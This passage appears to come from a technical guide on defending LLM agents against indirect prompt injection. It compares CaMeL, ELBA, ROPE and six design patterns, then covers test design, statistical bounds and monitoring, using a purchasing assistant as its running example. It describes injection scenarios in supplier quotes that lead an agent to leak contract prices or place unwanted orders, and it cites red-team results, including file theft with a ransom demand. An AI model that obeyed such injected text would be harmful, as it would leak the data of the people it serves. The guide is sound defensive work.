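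CaMeL did worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent often has to change its plan because of something it reads. Ma and colleagues found that it completed none of the tasks, even without an attack. Both comparisons come from developers of rival systems, and Ma and colleagues used older models that may write poor programs. But the result is plausible, since a program written in advance can't carry out steps that appear only in an email the agent hasn't opened yet.

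CaMeL also slows the agent down and needs upkeep. Each quarantined call is another model call, though a smaller and cheaper model may be good enough for extracting facts. *The Attack and Defense Landscape* reports that tracking data through variables adds substantial delay. Someone has to write and update the policies, and the DeepMind paper warns that frequent questions will tire users.

### ELBA: labels with a changeable plan

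ELBA, a system by Zhou and colleagues, lets the agent read something and then decide what to do next. The model writes short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type specifies what effects it may have. If a program could do something its type forbids, the software rejects it before running it. Labels enforce the remaining limits during the run. Whenever an agent reads untrusted data, its privileges fall to those of the data's source.

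To limit over-tainting, the main agent can have a sub-agent read the third quote and return a sealed result. The main agent can pass the result to a tool without opening it, so its own privileges don't fall. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, the sub-agent may use any tools its labels still allow.

Current models resisted AgentDojo's ordinary attacks, so Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received an injection, they removed its real task and gave it only the injected input. They tested each model in 735 such runs with the policies on and 735 with them off.

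| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, policies off | Attacks that succeeded, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 310 | 0 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 275 | 0 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 114 | 0 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 195 | 0 | 494 | 294 |

The zeros depend partly on a manual review, because the benchmark's scoring wrongly counted 29 runs as successful attacks. The zeros are still good evidence, since the test assumes that the injection has already fooled the model. The policies also reduced completed tasks by 33% to 44%.

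### ROPE: checking where each argument came from

Ma and colleagues designed ROPE for tasks like those in AgentDyn. It neither fixes the plan nor hides text from the agent. It checks only the sensitive arguments of tools that change something or send data out:

1. Before any run, the developer lists these tools and their sensitive arguments, and gives each argument a default rule about where its value may come from.
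2. When a request arrives, a language model called the router reads the request, the list and some trusted facts about the user's account. It can adjust the rules for this task, and it never reads quotes or tool results.
3. During the run, ordinary code records the origin of everything the agent reads, using evidence such as a verified sender or a protected field in a database. A document's own claims about its author don't count.
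4. When the agent proposes a sensitive call, ordinary code looks for each argument in the sources its rule accepts. The whole value must appear there, or the code blocks the call.

The purchasing assistant might have these rules if the buyer asks it to order 40 laptops from the cheapest supplier:

| Argument | Where the value may come from |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The router fixes it at 40 |
| Supplier | The company's list of approved suppliers |
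| Email recipient | The buyer's request |
| Email body | Anywhere |

A hijacked call to order 400 laptops fails, and so does an order from an unknown company. If the third supplier injects an instruction to send an email, the code blocks the email because the recipient's address isn't in the buyer's request.

Ma and colleagues prove that no value found only in text an attacker can write will reach an argument whose rule requires a trusted source. Rewording the injection can't change the decision on a given value, because the code never judges the wording. The proof needs three assumptions:

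- The records of origin are truthful.
- The developer's list includes every tool and argument that could do harm.
- The trusted records stay free of attackers' text.

The third assumption could fail during a run if the agent copied a supplier's words into the approved list. ROPE therefore requires every value written to a trusted record to come from the platform or to pass a rule at least as strict as any rule that later relies on that value. If the records start clean and no permitted write contaminates them, they remain clean throughout the run.

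With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, ROPE reduced the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 49.6% to 0.3%. When nobody was attacking it, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% without a defence. Among the other defences that let few attacks succeed, the agent completed the most tasks with DRIFT, at 18.3%.

The router used Claude Opus 4.8, and cheaper models loosened the default rules more often. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router, 5.8% of attacks succeeded. A developer can let the router tighten rules but never loosen them. This restriction cut the attack success rate to zero for every router tested, but with the three cheaper models, the agent completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks.

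The remaining failures are informative. Across both benchmarks and all models, 51 attacks succeeded:

- In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer, which promoted a hotel the attacker had chosen.
- In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient.
- In 7, the user had left a sensitive value to a source that the attacker could write to.

ROPE also blocked legitimate tasks. One user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because an attacker could have altered the number. The company avoids this problem for its suppliers if their account numbers are already in its records.

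ROPE controls where a value comes from, but it doesn't track who may read the message. Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to email a supplier about delivery, and the rule accepts any address in the supplier records. Those records include the third supplier's address, and the email body can contain anything, so a hijacked agent could send that supplier the contract prices without breaking a rule. A label on the prices would stop that email, so the two methods complement each other.

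### Six simpler designs

Many companies don't need an agent that can attempt any task. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can reliably guarantee the security of general-purpose agents built on current language models. They ask which narrower agents can be useful and still resist prompt injection. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

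| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Mislead a person who reads the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the arguments, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, which a later step combines | Falsify the value from its own document |
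| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted content only through variables | Change what a variable contains |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message once it has served its purpose | Plant an injection in content that stays in the context |

Map-reduce suits the buyer's comparison best. A separate, isolated model reads each quote and returns the price, delivery and warranty as numbers, replacing the reviewer who copied three values into a form in the earlier arrangement. Ordinary code checks that the values are numbers and builds the table. The third supplier could make the model reading its quote return a false price, but it could have put a false price in the quote anyway, and it can't affect how the other models read the other two quotes.

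The design would fail if the buyer wanted a judgement about the suppliers' warranty conditions, because a short list of numbers can't capture them. The isolated model would have to return text, which could carry an injection to the next model. The developer could show that text to the buyer as a quotation and keep it away from any model with tools.

Plan-then-execute is less strict. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. An injection in the calendar can't add a tool call or change the recipient, because the plan fixes both. The injection can still rewrite the whole message the boss receives.

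### What the guarantees cover

A deterministic limit guarantees that the agent can't break a stated rule, even if the attacker controls everything the model outputs, provided the software enforces the rule correctly at every step that has an effect and the labels or records it relies on are accurate. No classifier can guarantee this. The guarantee covers only the stated rules, so a run can still go wrong without breaking any of them.

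An agent's comparison of supplier quotes can be false even when labels show which quote each statement came from. A supplier can lie about its delivery times, or its quote can contain an injection that makes the model misreport a rival's. Meta says the Rule of Two doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer.

The agent can also choose badly among permitted actions. If the company has 30 approved suppliers, ROPE prevents an order from any other supplier, but an injection may still cause the agent to choose the most expensive of the 30. Having ordinary code pick the lowest price would prevent that, but it would not protect choices that depend on other criteria.

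The policy that a defence enforces may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues claim only that a sound deterministic defence has no false negatives relative to that policy. If a company's policy lets all purchasing staff read every contract, the software can send a confidential contract to a purchasing trainee without breaking the policy. Policies also go out of date as people change jobs and developers add tools.

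### Whether these designs are too restrictive

Kim and colleagues object that defences of this kind burden every run, although most runs contain no attack. Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL and ELBA, which supports this objection. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push users towards tools with less oversight, so a restrictive design can make a company less safe.

A policy's refusal need not end the task. Zhou and colleagues suggest using deterministic policies to decide which actions need a person's approval. Suppose a policy would refuse 40 of every 100 harmless emails. It would be unusable if its refusals were final, but it could instead send those 40 emails to a person for approval and let the rest through. If that person previously had to approve all 100, they would now get 60 fewer prompts.

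Another reply is that much of the drop in completed tasks comes from applying the same rules to every task. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing ROPE's router, which adjusts the rules to each request, with fixed policies. When every sensitive value had to come from the user's request, the agent completed 18.3% of tasks. With the router, it completed 36.7%, and the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 0.3%. The defence didn't cause all of the remaining failures. Of 215 harmless tasks that failed under ROPE, 119 involved no blocked call, and 100 of those also failed with no defence.

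Better records would recover more of the lost tasks. ROPE sometimes rejected a correct value because the agent had worded an event's title or an address slightly differently from the user. Fixed identifiers, such as supplier numbers, would prevent this. If electricity companies digitally signed their bills, software could check the signature and accept the account number on a genuine bill.

These replies are convincing for the purchasing assistant, whose tasks are predictable and whose company already keeps supplier records. They are weaker for an assistant whose user says "do whatever this email asks". In AgentDyn, every model tested failed the same three of the eight tasks of that kind, even without a defence. An assistant that completes such a task follows instructions from untrusted text because its user told it to, and a rule based on where instructions come from cannot separate those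 the user would have approved from the rest. The company can have the assistant prepare the work and a person approve each effect step, or it can decline to automate the task.

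## Testing the guarded agent

Suppose the developer gives the purchasing assistant 300 hostile quotes and no contract price leaves the company. The classifiers may have flagged every quote, or the model may have followed none of the requests in them. In the second case, the safe-stop never ran, so the developer still doesn't know whether it works.

She therefore has to test detection and the safe-stop separately. Detection depends on wording, which varies without limit, so she can only estimate its failure rate from a sample. The safe-stop is ordinary code that receives one of a few verdicts, so she can force each verdict and check what happens. A detector may be good enough even if it fails 1% of the time, but the same failure rate in the safe-stop's tests would mean its code has a bug.

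The statistical part has no settled procedure yet. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide by March 2026 and described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

### Four rounds of test runs

The developer needs a copy of the system in which the mail server and the order system record requests without carrying them out. She should score each run from those records, because the agent's answer can look normal after a hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which participants succeeded 8,648 times. Most scenarios required them to cause a harmful action and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer.

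1. **Honest tasks without attack.** The developer takes past requests with their real quotes and runs each one with the checks on and with them off. The difference in completed tasks is what the checks cost.
2. **Honest tasks with legitimate instructions in the documents.** These include contracts with notice requirements and quotes that tell software where the price table is. They need their own stop rate. If 10 of 50 such runs stop but only 4 of 450 ordinary ones do, the combined rate of 2.8% hides a serious problem with contracts.
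3. **Injected content at every source an outsider can write to.** She needs attacks for all twelve paths on her list. She reuses the honest tasks and adds only the injected text. Nguyen and colleagues also tag each injection with the channel it came through, which shows where an agent is weakest.
4. **Failures of the checks.** She withdraws the guardrail's permission, uses up its quota, cuts its network connection and sends it a document over its size limit. Every one of these runs should stop, even though the quotes are harmless, and the stop record should give the reason as an error.

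The attacks in round three must be able to succeed when the checks are off. If all 300 fail even then, a clean result with the checks on is no evidence that the checks help. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a test's value depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe systems. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails to break a system, that result is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of prompts that would expose an unsafe system only once in 1,000 tries.

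A set of attacks that has only beaten a weak model is probably too easy a test. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which discusses the same competition, reports that attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

Tests should count technical failures separately from refusals and blocked attacks. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet had refused 42% of the time, but a later audit found that all 91 supposed refusals were capacity failures at the provider. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents with tools, counts timeouts and missing calls to a check separately, and its main table excludes any result with more than 5% of them. Technical failures are especially easy to mistake for blocked attacks when an assistant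 fails closed, because every run stops if the classifier is down, and the classifier then appears to catch 100% of attacks.

### Forcing every verdict

To test the safe-stop, the developer replaces the model with a script that always outputs the same calls, first to open the three quotes and then to email the comparison to the buyer's manager. The script then outputs the answer for the buyer. A real model might not try to send an email during the test, and the safe-stop would then seem to work without having blocked anything.

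She also replaces the guardrail services with stand-ins that return whatever reply she chooses. The stand-ins should imitate the vendor's service, so that the test includes her code for translating its replies. For Amazon's guardrail, the stand-in returns `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`, raises an exception, or replies after six seconds when the limit is five. The late reply should be a pass, because faulty code might still act on it.

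The scripted run reaches the request check once, the call check and the result check four times each, and the answer check once, which makes ten checks in all. For each of the ten, the developer forces an intervention in one run, an error in another and a timeout in a third, while every other check passes. That takes 30 runs, plus one in which every check passes.

| Where she forces the verdict | Runs | Emails that should go out | Should the buyer see the answer? |
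|---|---|---|---|
| Any check up to and including the call check on the email | 24 | 0 | No |
| The result check after the email, or the answer check | 6 | 1 | No |
| Nowhere, because every check passes | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In the six late cases, the email has already gone out, so the test requires only that no effect step follows the forced verdict. The run in which everything passes confirms that the recording systems work and that the workflow doesn't stop every time.

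One run per case is enough when the same verdicts always take the code down the same path. With parallel branches, such as the ones that each check a quote and email an acknowledgement, the path can also depend on the order in which the checks finish. The developer should set that order in each test, since a harmful order might not turn up by chance. With three checks, there are six possible orders, three choices for which check doesn't pass, and three verdicts it can return, which makes 54 runs. If the branches meet before any effect step, all 54 should end without an email.

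To test retries, the stand-in is set to intervene on the first request and pass a second. The run must stop after the first request, without a retry. If the first reply is an error instead, the software may ask again, but if the check keeps failing, the software must go to the stop step after the fixed number of attempts. The order tool needs a different test, in which the recording system accepts an order but withholds the confirmation. The system should end up with one order, however many times the software retries.

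To test sub-agents, the developer forces an intervention inside one and confirms that the main agent also stops, without its model receiving the fixed sentence as a search result. She then forces an intervention in the main agent while the sub-agent is about to send an email, to check that the email isn't sent. If the sub-agent runs on another company's servers, she can't run this second test and has to assume that the email would go out. She also needs to test a run that the safe-stop only suspends. An order awaiting approval should still be pending after the software restarts.

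These tests cover only the sequences in the scripts. The path test on the workflow graph covers other routes to an effect step, but both kinds of test depend on the developer listing every effect step correctly.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose each attack has a probability $p$ of success and the developer runs $n$ independent trials. The chance that none succeeds is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

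$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no success in 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. With 30 trials it is about 10%, and reaching 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The bound means that a true rate above 1% would produce a clean result less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that also depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand. By Kaur's formula, 300 clean trials favour a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by about 4.5 to 1. For rarer failures the evidence is much weaker, and even 520 clean trials favour a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

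*NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, shows one way to report a test with no failures. With a policy gate in place, the agents took no unsafe action in 240 attack scenarios, and the paper reports the 0% rate with an upper bound of 1.58%. The formula above would give 1.24%, but the paper uses the two-sided Wilson interval, which is more cautious here.

Making the trials independent is harder than running many of them. If the 300 attacks are 25 rewordings of each of 12 ideas, and all rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the developer has in effect run only 12 trials, and the bound rises to 22%. The correct bound probably lies between 1% and 22%, and writing more distinct attacks would tighten it faster than writing more rewordings. *PACE* handles this problem by treating attacks that share a task as one cluster in its statistics.

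Results for a single path are also much less certain than the total. Three hundred attacks spread evenly over twelve paths give 25 each, and if all 25 fail, the upper bound on that path's attack success rate is still 11%. A developer mainly worried about contract prices leaking by email should run more of her trials on that path.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is more uncertain. Similarly, running each of 30 attacks ten times would show quite precisely how the assistant handles those 30, but would be weaker evidence of how it handles a new one.

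### When one success matters more than the average

Even 300 independent trials bound the success rate only for attacks like those tested. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) shows how much a new attack can change the result. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, where the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for that model, using some of the office tasks and holding others back. On the held-back tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

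Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and current ones resist attacks far better, so the 81% rate does not predict how the purchasing assistant will do. The gap between the two rates is still a reason to have someone write attacks for the finished system, with its checks and limits in place.

CAISI also tried attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. One task was to send an innocuous email, while another was to steal the user's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. NIST recommends looking at each task separately, since a rare success at stealing files can matter more than frequent success at sending a harmless message.

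In the later competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If participants had spread their attempts evenly across the models, Opus 4.5 would have faced about 21,000 and failed about 100 times. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so participants didn't run out of attacks that worked.

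The competition gave attackers unusual advantages, such as seeing the whole conversation before writing an injection. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. They didn't test attackers who adapt over several turns.

A supplier needs only one quote that works. If he can practise on a similar agent of his own, he can fail repeatedly without the company seeing it. An average success rate that includes such failures is then a poor guide to whether the quote he sends will work. When an attack succeeds in testing, the developer should find out what it accomplished and block the route it used. Adding the attack's text to the classifier's training data may stop that attack but leave the route open to others.

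### A release decision for the purchasing assistant

The company sets its limits before testing, so nobody can adjust them to fit the results. All the test results and costs below are invented. Version A can email any supplier on file and place orders totalling up to €5,000 without approval. Version B has the same order limit but can email only company addresses, and its order form has no free-text field. The developer writes new attacks for B, because reusing the ones that helped her repair A would make B look safer than it is.

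| Measure | Limit | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest runs that stopped | 2% | 14 of 1,000 | 16 of 1,000 |
| Honest runs with legitimate instructions that stopped | 5% | 9 of 200 | 9 of 200 |
| Attacks that every check missed | None set | 36 of 300 | 33 of 300 |
| Attacks that achieved their aim | 1% | 3 of 300 | 2 of 300 |
| Worst completed effect in the tests | €10,000 | Contract prices sent to a supplier | An unwanted order for €4,800 |
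| Failed forced-verdict tests | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Version A fails because it leaked contract prices, which the company values at €200,000, and because a timeout in one parallel branch let another branch send its email. The timeout caused the only failure in more than 80 forced-verdict tests, but the email would go out every time the branches finished in that order.

Version B meets every limit in testing, but its true attack success rate could easily be above the 1% limit, because two successes in 300 give a 95% upper bound of about 2.1%. The company therefore works out what it would lose if the measured rate were badly wrong. It expects 10 hostile quotes a year. A hijacked run of B could cost €10,000, made up of €5,000 for an unwanted order and €5,000 for a biased comparison that leads the buyer to overpay. A hijacked run of A could also leak the contract prices, which would bring the total to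 €210,000.

| Assumed attack success rate | Yearly loss, version A | Yearly loss, version B | Version B with approval for every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from the tests (2.6% for A, 2.1% for B) | €54,600 | €2,100 | €1,050 |
| 81%, as in CAISI's test | €1,701,000 | €81,000 | €40,500 |

Suppose the assistant saves work worth €50,000 a year. Version A isn't worth releasing even at the rate from the tests. Version B is worth releasing at that rate but would lose money at 81%. If a manager had to approve every order and caught the unwanted ones, B would still save more than it lost. The company should release B with these approvals and reconsider them after a few months.

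The false alarms are manageable. If the assistant makes 5,000 runs a year and a fifth of them involve documents with legitimate instructions, version B will wrongly stop about 110 runs. At 15 minutes each, that is about 27 hours of work a year.

### Retesting after a change

The forced-verdict tests make no model calls and take minutes, so the developer can run them after every change, including an update to LangGraph. The statistical tests cost more, and she can choose which ones to run based on what changed.

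| Change | What it can affect | Statistical tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | Whether it follows injections, and how it words ordinary calls | All honest tasks and all attacks |
| A tool, its description or its permissions | The paths from sources to effect steps | Attacks on every path through the tool, and honest tasks that use it |
| The system prompt | How the model handles both requests and documents | All honest tasks and a broad sample of attacks |
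| A classifier, its threshold or a judge's prompt | Misses and false alarms | Honest documents and attacks at that check |

A tool can change even if the company using it does nothing. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action in an update. It advises keeping the new action disabled until its owner has reviewed it, and testing tools in combination as well as alone.

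When comparing an old classifier with a new one, the developer should run both on the same documents and compare their verdicts on each document, because two classifiers with the same false positive rate can flag different documents. For example, each might flag 10 of 1,000 harmless documents. If only four of those documents are the same, the new classifier flags six that used to pass, and one supplier may have sent all six.

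If the software ran a fixed set of documents with known scores through the live check every week, changes in the scores would reveal a vendor's automatic update before buyers complained about its effects.

### What to monitor in use

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides from a leader of OWASP's work on agents, recommends watching for drift in behaviour, unexpected tool use and new communication partners. For the purchasing assistant, this could mean a contracts search when the buyer asked only for a comparison, an email to an address it has never used, or a supplier that suddenly comes first in nearly every comparison. Someone should check why that supplier now comes first, though it may simply have cut its prices.

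The company can count alarms and errors directly, but it can't count missed attacks, because a missed attack looks like an ordinary run. Random review is unlikely to find one. If 10 of 100,000 documents a year are hostile and staff review 600 at random, they have about a 6% chance of seeing a hostile one. Staff should spend their time on runs with unusual tools or recipients instead.

A fall in alarms can be as worrying as a rise. If a check normally flags 20 documents a week and then flags none, it has almost certainly stopped working, perhaps because someone left it in detect mode. If it normally flags two, there is about a 14% chance of a week with none even when the check is working. A daily test document that the check should always flag would show sooner whether it still works. The software should send the document through the live system, confirm that the run stops, and leave it out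 of the alarm statistics.

The stop record covers only runs that halt, so the software should log each action, decision and result in ordinary runs too. OpenAI also recommends response drills before a company gives an agent broad autonomy, including one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. In the purchasing assistant's drill, staff could time how long they take to stop the run, revoke the assistant's access to the contracts folder and find out whether any prices left the company.
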